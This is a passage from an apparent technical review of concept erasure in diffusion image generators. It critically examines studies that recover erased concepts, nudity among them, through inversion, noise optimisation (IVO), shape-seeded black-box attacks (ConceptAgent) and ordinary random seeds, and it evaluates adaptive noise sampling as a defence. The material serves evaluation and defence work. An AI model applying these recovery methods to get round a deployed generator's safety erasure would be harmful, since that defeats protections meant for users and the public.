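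A more accurate method, fixed-point iteration, solves the circular equation by repeated guessing. It takes z_{t−1} as the first guess for z_t, puts it into the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. If the guesses settle on one value, that value satisfies the exact relation. According to *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (2025), this often takes many rounds per step to give a satisfactory reconstruction. ReNoise, a popular variant, averages several of the predictions and adjusts them to look more like Gaussian noise.

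### Traces of the picture in the noise

Inversion can reconstruct a picture well without finding its original starting noise. In *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026) generated pictures of churches, bedrooms and faces from known noise, inverted them with several methods and compared the results with the true noise. Existing methods reconstructed the pictures reasonably well but consistently failed to recover the noise. Zeng and colleagues also generated pictures from points between the true and recovered noise. If the true and recovered noise are close, these pictures should all look like the original. Fixed-point methods did badly on this test, although their reconstructions were excellent.

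The approximation in standard inversion fails mostly at the start, where the latent is nearly clean. Zeng and colleagues found large errors there even with 1,000 steps. At the first step, the denoiser has to predict noise from a latent that contains none.

Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, found that these early errors are largest in smooth parts of a picture, such as sky. The recovered noise varies too little in those areas, and its neighbouring values are correlated. For SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, the strongest correlations within small patches averaged 0.155, against 0.036 for true random noise. In some models, the coarse shape of the original object was visible in the noise. Staniszewski and colleagues report that more advanced inversion methods did not fully solve the problem, but replacing the first inversion steps with ordinary random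 noising removed the correlations.

In a test of concept erasure, then, noise obtained from a photograph of a church may contain a faint church. That would give the model some help in drawing one, though much less than a lightly noised photograph does.

### Inverting pictures of erased concepts

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, by Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), is the largest study of inversion on erased models. They tested the hypothesis that once a concept is erased, no likely starting noise will let the model generate a high-quality picture of it. They call the starting noise a seed, meaning the whole array and not the seed number that some services accept.

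Rusanovsky and colleagues say a model remembers a picture if it can generate the picture with reasonable likelihood, whether this ability comes from the training images or from generalisation. By this definition, a model trained without any churches would still remember churches if it could rebuild a photograph of one from a likely seed.

The study covered nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, UCE, Ablating Concepts, Forget-Me-Not, SPM, SalUn, Scissorhands, EraseDiff and AdvUnlearn. The six concepts were church, parachute, tench, garbage truck, Van Gogh's style and nudity. Some methods were available for only some of the concepts. For example, UCE was tested only on Van Gogh's style and nudity, and Ablating Concepts only on Van Gogh's style.

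Rusanovsky and colleagues encoded each picture of an erased concept, used ReNoise to invert the resulting latent through the erased model, and ran the same model forwards from the seed this produced. They supplied the picture's caption as the prompt. They did the same with a reference set of unrelated photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned images. The procedure requires white-box access to the model.

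They measured the quality of each reconstruction by its peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(peak² / mean squared error)

The peak in peak signal-to-noise ratio is the largest possible pixel value, so at 25 dB the typical error is 5.6 percent of the full brightness range. Every combination of method and concept averaged at least 25 dB, and a classifier still recognised a church in 96 percent of the reconstructed church pictures.

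These results look less dramatic when compared with the base model's scores. Rusanovsky and colleagues report an average PSNR of 28.71 dB for churches in the base model and 28.71 to 28.76 dB in the seven erased models. For parachutes, the base model scored 32.47 dB and the erased models 32.29 to 32.50 dB. For tench, all eight models were within 0.01 dB of each other.

This close agreement suggests that the denoiser contributed little to the remaining error. Most of the error probably came from the unedited autoencoder, which loses some fine detail whenever it compresses a picture. That would also fit the lower scores for churches and Van Gogh's paintings, which have more fine texture than parachutes. If so, PSNR mainly shows that ReNoise can take a latent to noise and back accurately, whether or not a concept has been erased.

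Null-text inversion, a less accurate method, did show some differences between the models. It adjusts the vectors of the empty prompt to improve the reconstruction. In a test on nudity, reconstruction quality was 30.08 dB for the base model, 30.02 for UCE and 26.98 for SalUn. SalUn's lower figure could mean that it removed more of the concept or did more general damage to the denoiser.

### A church in shuffled patches

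Rusanovsky and colleagues also asked whether inversion is too powerful for this purpose. They cut a picture of a church into 8-by-8 patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result through a model with churches erased. They then generated a picture from the resulting seed and put that picture's patches back in the original order.

The reassembled picture had a CLIP similarity of 0.29 to the word "church", only about 10 percent below the original's 0.32, but a classifier's score for "church" fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001. The model had rebuilt the scrambled picture with a PSNR of 15 dB, compared with 26.3 dB for the intact church, so the typical error was almost four times as large.

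Rusanovsky and colleagues think the model's ability to generalise to such an unusual picture may conflict with concept erasure. They also take the drop in quality as a sign that their analysis gives sensible results, since an unnatural picture is harder to rebuild.

The test also shows that a seed can supply a large part of a picture. The model's weights can't have encoded that particular random arrangement of patches, so to the extent that the patches came out in the right places, the seed must have specified their positions. A seed may similarly specify where the tower and roof go in a picture of an intact church.

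The poor reconstruction still suggests that the model's knowledge matters, but it doesn't show which knowledge. A scrambled picture differs from a photograph of a church in almost every respect, including the sharp edges between patches that no ordinary photograph has. A natural photograph of an object the model had never learned would be more informative. Running the scrambled picture through the base model would also help show whether the erasure affected the result.

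### How likely is a seed?

An erased model might rebuild a church only from a very peculiar seed that random sampling would never produce. To check this, Rusanovsky and colleagues calculated how probable each seed is under the standard Gaussian from which the model normally draws its starting noise. They used the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which is lower for more likely arrays. For an array z of k numbers,

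NLL(z) = (k/2) · ln(2π) + ½ · Σ z_i²

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a latent has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, so the first term is always 15,056. In a random draw, each z_i² averages 1, so the second term averages 8,192 and the total averages 23,248. Each ½ · z_i² has a variance of ½, so the total has a standard deviation of √8,192, or about 90.

The table places four latents on this scale. The NLLs of the two church seeds come from the paper, and the other figures are calculated from the formula. Length is the square root of Σ z_i².

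| Latent | NLL | Length | Standard deviations from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 15,056 | 0 | −90.5 |
| Seed of the intact church | 23,050 | 126.4 | −2.2 |
| Average random draw | 23,248 | 128.0 | 0 |
| Seed of the shuffled church | 23,890 | 132.9 | +7.1 |

The all-zero latent is the most likely single array, but it generates a poor picture. Rusanovsky and colleagues say this is because the denoiser almost certainly never received such an input during training.

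This happens because the most likely outcome need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. But 1,000 tosses almost always give about 600 heads, because there are vastly more sequences with about that many. Similarly, a Gaussian's density is highest at zero, but so many more arrays lie further out that random draws almost always have a length close to 128.

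A good seed should therefore have an NLL close to 23,248, and a much lower value is as suspicious as a much higher one. The intact church's seed is a little unusual, since only about 1 in 70 random draws would have an NLL that low. The shuffled church's seed is only 5 percent longer, but random sampling would essentially never produce it.

More seriously, NLL depends only on the array's Euclidean norm. Sorting all 16,384 numbers from smallest to largest would turn the array into a smooth ramp that looks nothing like noise, but would leave the NLL unchanged.

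The NLL can miss a faint picture in the same way. For example, when a church's latent is noised to ᾱ_t = 0.01, the picture's weight is 0.1. If the picture's values spread about as widely as the noise, the mixture has the same expected NLL as pure noise. But averaging over patches of 16 by 16 positions reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.06 while leaving much of the picture's broad layout at about 0.1. The denoiser could therefore pick up a layout that the NLL doesn't detect. The correlations that Staniszewski and colleagues measured are a better check for such traces.

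Inverting a very strange picture can also produce a seed with an unremarkable NLL. In one example, Rusanovsky and colleagues generated a picture from a latent with an NLL of about 80 million. Inverting the picture gave a seed with an NLL of about 24,000, but the reconstruction reached only 19.6 dB. They therefore treat a seed's likelihood as meaningful only when the reconstruction is good.

### Comparing erased and unrelated pictures

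Because individual NLLs are hard to interpret, Rusanovsky and colleagues compared whole sets of seeds. They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how much work it would take to reshape one histogram into another, and defined the relative distance as

d = EMD(erased-concept seeds, random noise) / EMD(reference seeds, random noise)

Each distance compares the NLLs of two sets. A value near 1 means that pictures of the erased concept have seeds about as close to random noise as those of unrelated photographs. A high value is supposed to indicate successful erasure. The paper illustrates the scale with two artificial examples, in which clearly separate histograms have a relative distance of 43.02 and overlapping histograms have one of 2.49.

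The highest value among the tested erasures was also 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, though the supplement gives 2.43 for the same case. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that none of the methods made the concept's pictures unlikely. The supplement's figures for four objects also include the base model.

| Model | Church | Parachute | Tench | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.06 | 2.17 | 0.52 | 1.98 |
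| ESD | 2.00 | 2.43 | 0.42 | 1.86 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 1.96 | 2.12 | 0.53 | 1.83 |
| SPM | 2.01 | 2.17 | 0.50 | 1.94 |
| SalUn | 1.78 | 1.77 | 0.49 | 1.71 |
| EraseDiff | 1.89 | 2.04 | 0.47 | 1.71 |
| Scissorhands | 2.17 | 2.22 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.90 | 2.15 | 0.52 | 1.84 |

The choice of object affects the score far more than the erasure does. Parachutes score 2.17 and tench 0.52 in the base model, which can draw parachutes well. Most of ESD's score of 2.43 for parachutes was therefore there before the erasure. Only 5 of the 28 erasures have a higher relative distance than the base model.

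Even the small increase for ESD is misleading. The supplement lists the distances behind each ratio, and they appear to be squared. For ESD and parachutes, the distance from random noise is 386,000 for the parachute seeds and 159,100 for the reference seeds, while the two sets are only 49,500 apart. Ordinary distances can't do this, because a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct one. The square roots, 621, 399 and 222, satisfy this rule.

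On this reading, ESD moved the parachute seeds closer to random noise, from 673 in the base model to 621. The ratio rose only because the reference seeds moved by a larger proportion, from 457 to 399. By this measure, the erasure did not make parachutes less likely.

These distances also qualify the word "likely". With a standard deviation of about 90, even the reference seeds are more than four standard deviations from an average random draw, and the parachute seeds are nearly seven. A few extreme seeds could account for part of this. Still, the evidence shows that the seeds of erased and unrelated pictures are similar, which is a weaker claim than that a user drawing random noise might come across them.

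Rusanovsky and colleagues repeated the analysis on FLUX with an adapted version of UCE. The erased model reconstructed parachute images at 34.01 dB, compared with 34.02 dB for the base model. They note that other researchers had already found this adaptation ineffective at erasing concepts, so the result is weak evidence about successful erasures.

Erased models do have seeds that produce good pictures of the concept and are about as likely as the seeds of ordinary photographs, which refutes the study's hypothesis as stated. But almost any picture has some seed, because a deterministic sampler is nearly reversible, and the study did not include a model that had never learned the concept. TINA+, the inversion test by Xiang and colleagues, also relies on this reversibility.

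### Many seeds for one picture

If a church picture had only one seed, an erasure method might be able to block that seed. Rusanovsky and colleagues looked for several different seeds of the same picture. They started from the latent of an unrelated photograph and gradually changed it until the decoder turned it into the church picture. They then inverted that latent through the erased model to get a seed. Different starting photographs gave different latents, and so different seeds, for nearly the same picture.

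They did this for five pictures per concept and found at least ten seeds for each. With an ESD model, they found 1,000 seeds for one picture of a garbage truck. The average cosine distance between those seeds was 0.71, where 0 means two seeds point in the same direction and 1 means they are at right angles, as independent random draws typically are. They suspect many more seeds exist and suggest that erasing a concept completely may be intractable.

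However, the variety doesn't appear to come from the erased denoiser. The method creates the different latents with the decoder, before it uses the denoiser, and the base model produced almost the same variety. For churches, the average cosine distance was 0.63 in the base model and 0.62 in the ESD model. The result shows that many different latents decode to similar pictures, which would make it difficult to block a picture one seed at a time, but it isn't additional evidence that the denoiser kept the concept.

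The reconstructions were also worse than with a single seed. The average for churches fell from about 28.7 dB to between 22.9 and 23.5 dB. The relative distances fell for parachutes, to between 0.20 and 0.34, but rose to 6.57 for Van Gogh's style erased with ESD. The paper describes the distances as lower in this experiment, although 6.57 is well above the 2.49 it gives as the highest in the single-seed test. The base model's figure for Van Gogh also rose, to 4.89, so much of this increase is again unrelated to erasure.

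### Short-term and long-term forgetting

*Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025) used inversion to divide erasures into two kinds, with names borrowed from psychology. In short-term forgetting, the model still encodes the concept but has lost access to it, and the concept is easy to recover. In long-term forgetting, the erasure has changed or replaced the model's representation of the concept, and the concept is hard to recover.

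They first use inversion to distinguish short-term from long-term forgetting. Forgetting is short-term if the erased model reproduces a picture of the concept after inversion, and long-term if the inverted latents deviate from the original picture. The only evidence for this version is a figure comparing ESD and MACE on pictures generated by the base model. ESD reproduced the erased content, while MACE's output deviated from it.

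The figure gives no success rates. It also relies on standard DDIM inversion, so MACE's reconstructions may have failed because its edits to the model made the approximation less accurate. Rusanovsky and colleagues did not test MACE with their more accurate method, ReNoise. If ReNoise rebuilt the same pictures through MACE, inaccurate inversion would explain the earlier failure better than erasure would.

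The rest of the evidence comes from further training. Polowczyk and colleagues inverted a few pictures of the erased concept partway to noise, blended the latents to get more examples, and used the erased model to turn the latents back into pictures. They then trained a small LoRA adapter on these pictures, which took about 15 minutes, and tested the model with ordinary prompts.

The table shows the percentage of 50 images in which a classifier recognised the object. The base model would score 100 percent because the researchers used prompts that had already worked on it.

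| Method | Church, erased | Church, after training | Parachute, erased | Parachute, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 52 | 88 | 52 | 96 |
| SPM | 44 | 86 | 26 | 74 |
| ESD | 14 | 76 | 6 | 82 |
| SalUn | 10 | 66 | 8 | 86 |
| EraseDiff | 6 | 54 | 4 | 54 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| Scissorhands | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Polowczyk and colleagues summarise these results with a recovery score, the share of the lost performance that training restored. ESD's parachute score rose from 6 to 82 percent, regaining 76 of the 94 points it had lost, for a recovery score of 81 percent.

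Training also restored parachutes on FLUX, raising the score from 0 to 61 percent after ESD and from 35 to 59 percent after UCE. It did much less for Van Gogh's style, where ESD's score rose only from 16 to 28 percent and the scores for UCE, Ablating Concepts and AdvUnlearn did not change. Polowczyk and colleagues nevertheless describe the style as easy to reactivate and show convincing examples.

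As with the DreamBooth tests by Liu and Zhang, these gains can't show how much of the concept the erased models had kept, because the adapter could have learned it from the training pictures. The best evidence that the adapter did more than copy those pictures is a nudity test in which training on pictures of one sex also raised the detector's counts for the other. But a model may generalise from one sex to the other even if it hasn't kept the concept.

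A method's category also depends on the concept it erases, as Polowczyk and colleagues acknowledge. They class SalUn as long-term for nudity, where its recovery score was 8 percent, but its score for parachutes was 85 percent, higher than ESD's. The two categories therefore describe particular edited models better than they describe erasure methods.

Inversion and further training can give conflicting results, as they did for AdvUnlearn. It resisted retraining, and Polowczyk and colleagues infer that it had overwritten the concept's visual features. But they also describe it as a method that edits the text encoder, and their adapter changed the denoiser, so the edited text encoder probably still blocked the concept's name. In inversion tests by Rusanovsky and colleagues, AdvUnlearn's parachute model scored almost the same as the base model, as expected if the denoiser was unchanged.

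Scissorhands resisted retraining for a different reason. Its church and parachute models drew even ordinary scenes badly, with FIDs of 106 and 69, compared with 17 for the base model. Rusanovsky and colleagues measured a PSNR of 32.48 dB for parachutes in their own Scissorhands model and 32.47 dB in the base model. If that model was similarly damaged, a generator can lose much of its general ability and still rebuild a parachute from inverted noise as accurately as before. M-ErasureBench scores its inverted latents by whether the concept appears, so such a model could also be scored as having kept the concept of parachutes.

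## Optimised starting noise and ordinary random noise

Users of an image generator normally take whatever starting noise the random number generator supplies. A model with churches erased may redraw a church from noise obtained by inverting a picture of one, yet never draw one for an ordinary user. Another model may pass a test and later draw a church because a user got different noise.

### Three claims about noise

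The weakest claim is that some starting noise makes the erased model produce the concept. We learn little about the erasure from this, because a nearly reversible sampler can produce almost any picture from some starting noise.

The claim that someone can find such noise by searching is stronger, and its practical importance depends on what the search requires. A search that needs the model's weights is mostly relevant to people who download the model. They could also restore the concept by fine-tuning, so such a search is more useful for testing the erasure than for attacking it.

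The strongest claim is that ordinary random noise produces the concept at a measurable rate. Users then need no skill and may get the concept by accident. This claim implies the other two, since repeatedly drawing new noise is itself a search, but neither of them implies it. If only one noise array in a trillion produces a church, a gradient search might still find it, but hardly anyone would come across it by chance.

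Low rates matter when people generate many images. If a share p of random draws produces the concept, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent draws is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A user who generates 100 images will probably get a church, but a tester who does the same has a 37 percent chance of seeing none. Even 500 images without a church rule out only rates above about 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

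The formula assumes that every draw has the same chance of giving a church. An average of 1 percent over 100 prompts could also come from one prompt that always gives a church and 99 that never do, in which case new noise would not change the result for any prompt. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to run each prompt with several random draws.

### What a noise search changes

Gradient-based noise optimisation adjusts the 16,384 numbers in the starting latent and leaves the weights and the prompt unchanged. Someone with access to the weights scores how close the model is to the desired result, shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats. By contrast, methods that retrain the weights test how easily a model relearns a concept. For example, *LURE* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned erased models on three pictures per concept.

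The score has to come from something that carries information about the concept, such as a classifier, a reference picture or another model that can still draw it. How much of that information ends up in the noise depends on how the search uses the score. Picking the best of 1,000 random draws adds only about 10 bits, but a gradient can adjust every number in the latent, so it could encode a rough picture in the noise. If the score rewards imitating the base model, some of the concept may come from the base model.

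### IVO and its guide model

*The Illusion of Forgetting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented a noise search called IVO. It requires a reference picture, a guide model (by default the unerased Stable Diffusion 1.4) and white-box access to the erased model. The search starts from noise inverted from the reference picture and is steered by the guide model's noise predictions, so both the picture and the guide model could supply part of the concept.

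Li and colleagues tested eleven erasure methods on objects, artistic style and unsafe content. The table shows IVO's success rates in percent for the harmless concepts. A dash marks a combination they did not report, and the averages exclude these. UnlearnDiffAtk, which Liu and colleagues also used for comparison, is a white-box search for altered prompts.

| Erasure method | Parachute | Garbage truck | Tench | Van Gogh |
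|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100 | 96 | 56 | 90 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| SPM | 100 | 92 | 86 | 100 |
| SalUn | 90 | 44 | 2 | – |
| RECE | 62 | 46 | – | 96 |
| AdvUnlearn | 74 | 32 | 2 | 90 |
| STEREO | – | – | 12 | 62 |
| UCE | – | – | – | 100 |
| Ablating Concepts | – | – | – | 98 |
| IVO, average | 87.7 | 68.3 | 43.0 | 91.8 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, average | 49.0 | 66.7 | 39.7 | 10.5 |

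For nudity, IVO averaged 79.6 percent and UnlearnDiffAtk 59.8 percent. SalUn held IVO to 16 percent there.

The search clearly helps recover parachutes. Ordinary prompts produced a parachute in 0.0 percent of images from the RECE model and 1.7 percent from the SalUn model, compared with 62 and 90 percent with IVO. But for garbage trucks and tench, IVO did little better on average than altered prompts. Its large lead on Van Gogh's style is hard to interpret because the same text attack reached 97.2 percent in tests by Liu and colleagues, though their lenient scoring may partly explain that figure.

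A failed search is poor evidence that a model has lost a concept. IVO recovered tench in only 2 percent of cases after erasure with AdvUnlearn. If Li and colleagues used the text-encoder version of AdvUnlearn, the denoiser was unchanged and the search missed what the denoiser still encodes about tench. Altered prompts recovered garbage trucks every time against AdvUnlearn, while IVO did so in 32 percent of cases.

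Li and colleagues conclude that most erasures break the link between words and visual knowledge but leave the knowledge intact. They reason that a model without the knowledge could never draw the concept, whereas erased models sometimes do. These occasional successes show that some of the knowledge survived, but not that all of it did, because a model with partial knowledge could also succeed occasionally.

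### How much the guide supplies

One way to examine the guide's contribution is to replace the base model with a guide that has also had the concept erased. Li and colleagues tried five such guides. The table shows IVO's success rates with these guides against three target models, in percent.

| Guide model | Target: ESD | Target: UCE | Target: AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 100 | 100 |
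| ESD | 98 | 98 | 92 |
| UCE | – | 98 | 92 |
| AdvUnlearn | – | 100 | 84 |
| STEREO | 44 | 56 | 34 |
| RECE | 38 | 54 | 18 |

The guide evidently doesn't need to be able to generate the concept from its name, because ESD and UCE guides worked almost as well as the base model. But this doesn't show that the target model supplied the concept. When a UCE model guides a search against the same UCE model, and both receive the same noise, their predictions agree, so the guide has nothing to correct. In that case, much of that 98 percent may come from the starting noise, which the search got from a picture of the concept.

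The choice of guide still has a large effect. Against AdvUnlearn, the success rate fell from 100 percent to 18 percent when RECE replaced the base model as guide. A guide that strongly suppresses the concept probably pulls the search away from it.

Another ablation varied the noise from which the search started. For nudity, the success rate was 84 percent when the search started from an inverted picture of the concept, 68 percent from random noise and 62 percent from an inverted picture of something harmless. Starting from a concept picture therefore helps but isn't necessary. The ablation doesn't include success rates for the same noise before any adjustment, so it doesn't show how much the search added.

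Li and colleagues also compared IVO's results with the reference pictures. The base model's images from the inverted noise closely resembled the reference pictures, while IVO's resembled them only slightly. This is decent evidence that IVO wasn't copying one particular picture, but the noise could still have supplied a general shape that many parachute pictures share, such as a canopy above a small figure.

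IVO is limited as an attack because it needs a guide and full access. Li and colleagues transferred their results to three models protected by a safeguard that steers generation at run time. IVO succeeded in 48 percent of cases on Stable Diffusion XL, 60 percent on Stable Diffusion 3 and 76 percent on FLUX. Ring-A-Bell, a text attack that needs no access to the target's weights, reached 52, 58 and 96 percent on the same models.

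### Borrowing the shape of another object

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) presented ConceptAgent, an attack that needs neither the weights nor gradients, in *Whispers in the Noise*. They call it black-box, although the attacker must be able to start generation from a picture, as many services allow. The attack gives the starting state a rough shape and colours, taken from a permitted object that looks somewhat like the erased one, instead of optimising noise. A multimodal language model then selects among the results.

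The table shows the percentage of 200 images in which ResNet-50 recognised the erased object, first for ordinary prompts and then for ConceptAgent with GPT-5 making the choices.

| Model | Golf ball | Tench | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary prompts only | 95.0 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| UCE | 0.5 → 79.5 | 0.0 → 79.0 | 0.5 → 78.0 |
| RECE | 0.0 → 77.0 | 0.0 → 72.0 | 0.0 → 67.0 |
| SPEED | 31.0 → 75.5 | 45.0 → 67.5 | 4.5 → 73.0 |

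With Gemini 3.0 or a smaller Qwen model in place of GPT-5, the rates for these objects stayed between 65 and 85 percent.

This attack gives better evidence that the model retains the erased concept than restoring a church from a photograph of a church does, because no picture of the erased object enters the model. A white disc could become an orange, a moon or a golf ball. But the attack's prompts also describe the object's texture and material. If a model can draw any dimpled white sphere, the classifier might label the result a golf ball even if the model hasn't retained that specific concept.

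Selection may also account for a good part of the success rates, because the attack can choose from up to 300 candidates. Under ordinary prompts, UCE's model showed golf balls in 0.5 percent of images. If each candidate had only that chance and each reported image was the best of 300, at least one candidate would show a golf ball 78 percent of the time, which is almost exactly the attack's success rate. A fair baseline would let the same language model choose among 300 ordinary images from the erased model.

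Sun and colleagues also switched between the erased and base models during generation, which helps to explain why the starting state matters. When the erased model ran the early steps and the base model finished, the concept did not return. When the base model ran the early steps with the concept's name and then continued without any text, the concept stayed. These examples are illustrative and come without success rates, but they are consistent with the handover tests by Lu and colleagues. The prompt has much of its effect early, while the layout is forming. If random noise already favours a suitable layout, the concept may depend less on the prompt, so an erasure might fail for some noise draws and hold for others.

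### Erased concepts under random noise

In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with ordinary random noise. For each of ten objects, they generated 500 images with different random seeds and counted those that ResNet-50 labelled as the erased object. The last column below applies the earlier formula to ESD's rates.

| Object | Base model | UCE | ESD | Chance of at least one in 100 ESD images |
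|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 73.8% | 8.4% | 2.6% | 93% |
| Golf ball | 97.4% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 89% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% | 14.8% | 1.2% | 70% |
| Parachute | 98.0% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 33% |
| Tench | 78.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Unknown; none in 500 |

Random noise contains no church, and nobody supplied a picture, so a real church among these images must come from the model's weights. The lowest rates are weaker evidence because they rest on so few images. ESD's 0.4 percent for parachutes is two images out of 500, which two classifier mistakes would explain.

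The main experiment used 200 prompts from a nudity benchmark. Komaei Koma and colleagues ran each prompt with the benchmark's fixed seed and then with 20 random seeds, which gave 4,000 images per method. They also calculated a re-emergence rate, which is how often nudity appeared with the random seeds for prompts that had produced none with the fixed seed. All results are percentages.

| Method | Fixed seed | 20 random seeds | Re-emergence |
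|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84.5 | 85.2 | 70 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0 | 81.1 | 55 |
| UCE | 35.5 | 33.5 | 25 |
| EAP | 32.5 | 28.6 | 25 |
| MACE | 30.5 | 30.9 | 22 |
| Receler | 19.5 | 17.3 | 12 |
| ESD | 14.0 | 12.8 | 7 |
| ACE | 14.0 | 12.3 | 4 |
| SalUn | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1 |

(EAP protects the concepts that an erasure is most likely to damage. ACE also trains the null-text prediction.)

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a "safety illusion" created by tests with a single seed. The first two columns support a narrower claim. Testing 200 prompts with one seed each estimated the average failure rate about as well as testing them with 20 seeds each, but it couldn't show that an individual prompt was safe. With ESD, prompts that looked safe in the first test still produced nudity in 7 percent of later draws. If all those prompts had the same 7 percent chance, 20 draws would produce nudity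 at least once for 77 percent of them. The true figure is probably lower because some prompts are riskier than others.

The prompt also matters a great deal. ESD's overall rate of 12.8 percent and re-emergence rate of 7 percent imply that prompts that failed with the fixed seed failed again in nearly half of the later draws. Calling some seeds "bad" is a simplification, since the same noise may be harmless with another prompt.

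Komaei Koma and colleagues also argue that the concept survives in particular regions of the noise space, and illustrate this with a two-dimensional map of 4,000 noise arrays that has distinct peaks. The map is weak evidence for this claim, though the measured rates don't depend on the map. Independent arrays of 16,384 Gaussian numbers all lie at nearly the same distance from one another, so any map that places some of them close together mostly reflects the mapping method.

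### Training on the noise that still fails

Many erasure methods, including ESD, train on output from the model being edited, so a growing share of training goes to cases that no longer need it. Komaei Koma and colleagues' adaptive noise sampling keeps each method's training objective but changes which noise it learns from.

At each step, the model generates images from N random arrays, and a separate classifier gives each image a confidence A_i between 0 and 1 that it shows the concept. Each array then gets the weight

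w_i = A_i / (Ẑ + γ)

where Ẑ is the average confidence over all N images and γ is a small constant, 0.0001, that prevents division by zero. The weights approximate training on a modified noise distribution, in which an array's ordinary Gaussian probability is multiplied by the classifier's confidence. In the main experiments N was 20, and only the four arrays with the highest weights contributed to the update.

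Suppose that two of the 20 images score 0.9, two score 0.1 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.1, so the four nonzero weights are about 9, 9, 1 and 1. The two images that clearly show the concept therefore get 90% of the total weight, compared with 10% under ordinary sampling.

The method becomes less efficient as failures get rarer. At a failure rate of 1 percent, a batch of 20 random draws includes a failure only 18 percent of the time. In the other batches, the weights favour whichever harmless images the classifier scores slightly higher. The constant γ reduces those updates only when the average confidence is around 0.0001 or below.

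### Gains and costs of adaptive sampling

For nudity, adaptive sampling reduced failures with all four methods that Komaei Koma and colleagues modified. They trained with one classifier and measured the results below with another, so the models can't have scored well merely by exploiting the training classifier's mistakes. Each pair gives the standard method first and the adaptive version second. The unedited model's FID was 17.83.

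| Method | Nudity, 20 random seeds (%) | Re-emergence (%) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 12.8 → 5.0 | 7 → 2 | 18.49 → 18.32 |
| ACE | 12.3 → 1.5 | 4 → 0.5 | 18.45 → 18.97 |
| EAP | 28.6 → 16.0 | 25 → 10 | 16.70 → 17.75 |
| Receler | 17.3 → 8.2 | 12 → 6 | 18.66 → 17.27 |

Image quality changed little. FID improved by 1.39 for Receler and worsened by 1.05 for EAP, and the changes for ESD and ACE were smaller. SalUn had a lower failure rate than most of the adaptive versions, but its FID was 22.97 and its images matched ordinary prompts less well.

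Five human annotators judged 2,000 images per method, from 100 of the prompts, and confirmed that the adaptive versions produced less nudity. They found nudity in 24.0 percent of standard ESD's images and 2.8 percent of the adaptive version's, a bigger improvement than the classifier had measured. For Receler, the rate fell only from 33.0 to 21.8 percent. The classifier had found nudity in 8.2 percent of adaptive Receler's images, which probably understates what a person would notice.

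The results for objects are less favourable. Averaged over the ten objects, the share of images showing the erased object fell slightly for ESD, from 1.2 to 1.0 percent, but rose from 0.1 to 0.7 percent for Receler, from 1.0 to 1.3 percent for ACE and from 0.0 to 1.1 percent for EAP. However, accuracy on the other objects improved, from 72.5 to 79.9 percent for Receler and by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points for the other methods.

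Adaptive sampling raised the rate at which Receler still produced churches from 0.4 to 4.4 percent. Over 100 random draws, this raises the chance of at least one church from 33 to 99 percent. Komaei Koma and colleagues call the loss of erasure negligible, which is hard to accept for a method meant to stop concepts from returning under new noise. Shorter training may partly explain the loss. The adaptive versions of ACE and EAP made 500 and 300 updates, compared with 2,000 for the standard versions. Fewer updates would do less damage to other objects but could also leave more of the erased one.

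Artistic styles showed no such trade-off. Across ten styles, the share of images without the erased style rose from 95.2 to 99.3 percent for EAP and from 95.5 to 96.1 percent for ESD. ACE and Receler were already at 100 percent, and all four methods preserved other styles and objects slightly better than before.

Training takes longer despite using fewer updates, because the model generates 20 complete images before each update. On a single A100 graphics card, the time rose from 4 hours 28 minutes to 7 hours 32 minutes for ESD, and from 3 hours 22 minutes to 4 hours 15 minutes for EAP. The remedy also needs a classifier for the concept and an erasure method that trains in repeated steps, so it can't improve a closed-form edit such as UCE.

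The gains for nudity were smaller on newer generators. Failures fell from 31.1 to 23.5 percent on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 25.1 to 17.6 percent on FLUX, each with an erasure method made for that kind of model.

Although the training changed only the choice of noise, it also made the models more resistant to altered prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against ESD for nudity fell from 76.4 to 23.3 percent. One likely reason is that training on images that still show the concept weakens the visual knowledge that altered prompts rely on. Komaei Koma and colleagues did not test optimised noise, inverted seeds or supplied pictures. Their training uses only random noise, while IVO constructs its noise array number by number and may produce one that random sampling practically never would.

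## Telling recovered knowledge from content the user supplied

When an erased model draws a church from a supplied picture, or from noise computed from one, the result may be recovery or reproduction. It is recovery if the model drew on visual knowledge it still holds, and reproduction if the concept-specific content came from the supplied input. For a church, concept-specific content is whatever distinguishes it from other buildings, such as a belfry or a spire with a cross. Stone, sky and straight edges don't count, because the model needs them for many other pictures.

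A single image can combine the two, so the distinction is easier to apply to success rates. Suppose researchers run the same inputs through the base model, the erased model and a negative control, which here is a similar model trained without any churches. When the control produces a church, the concept-specific content must have come from the input. The other two scores can then be compared with the control's:

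recovered share = (s_erased − s_control) / (s_base − s_control)

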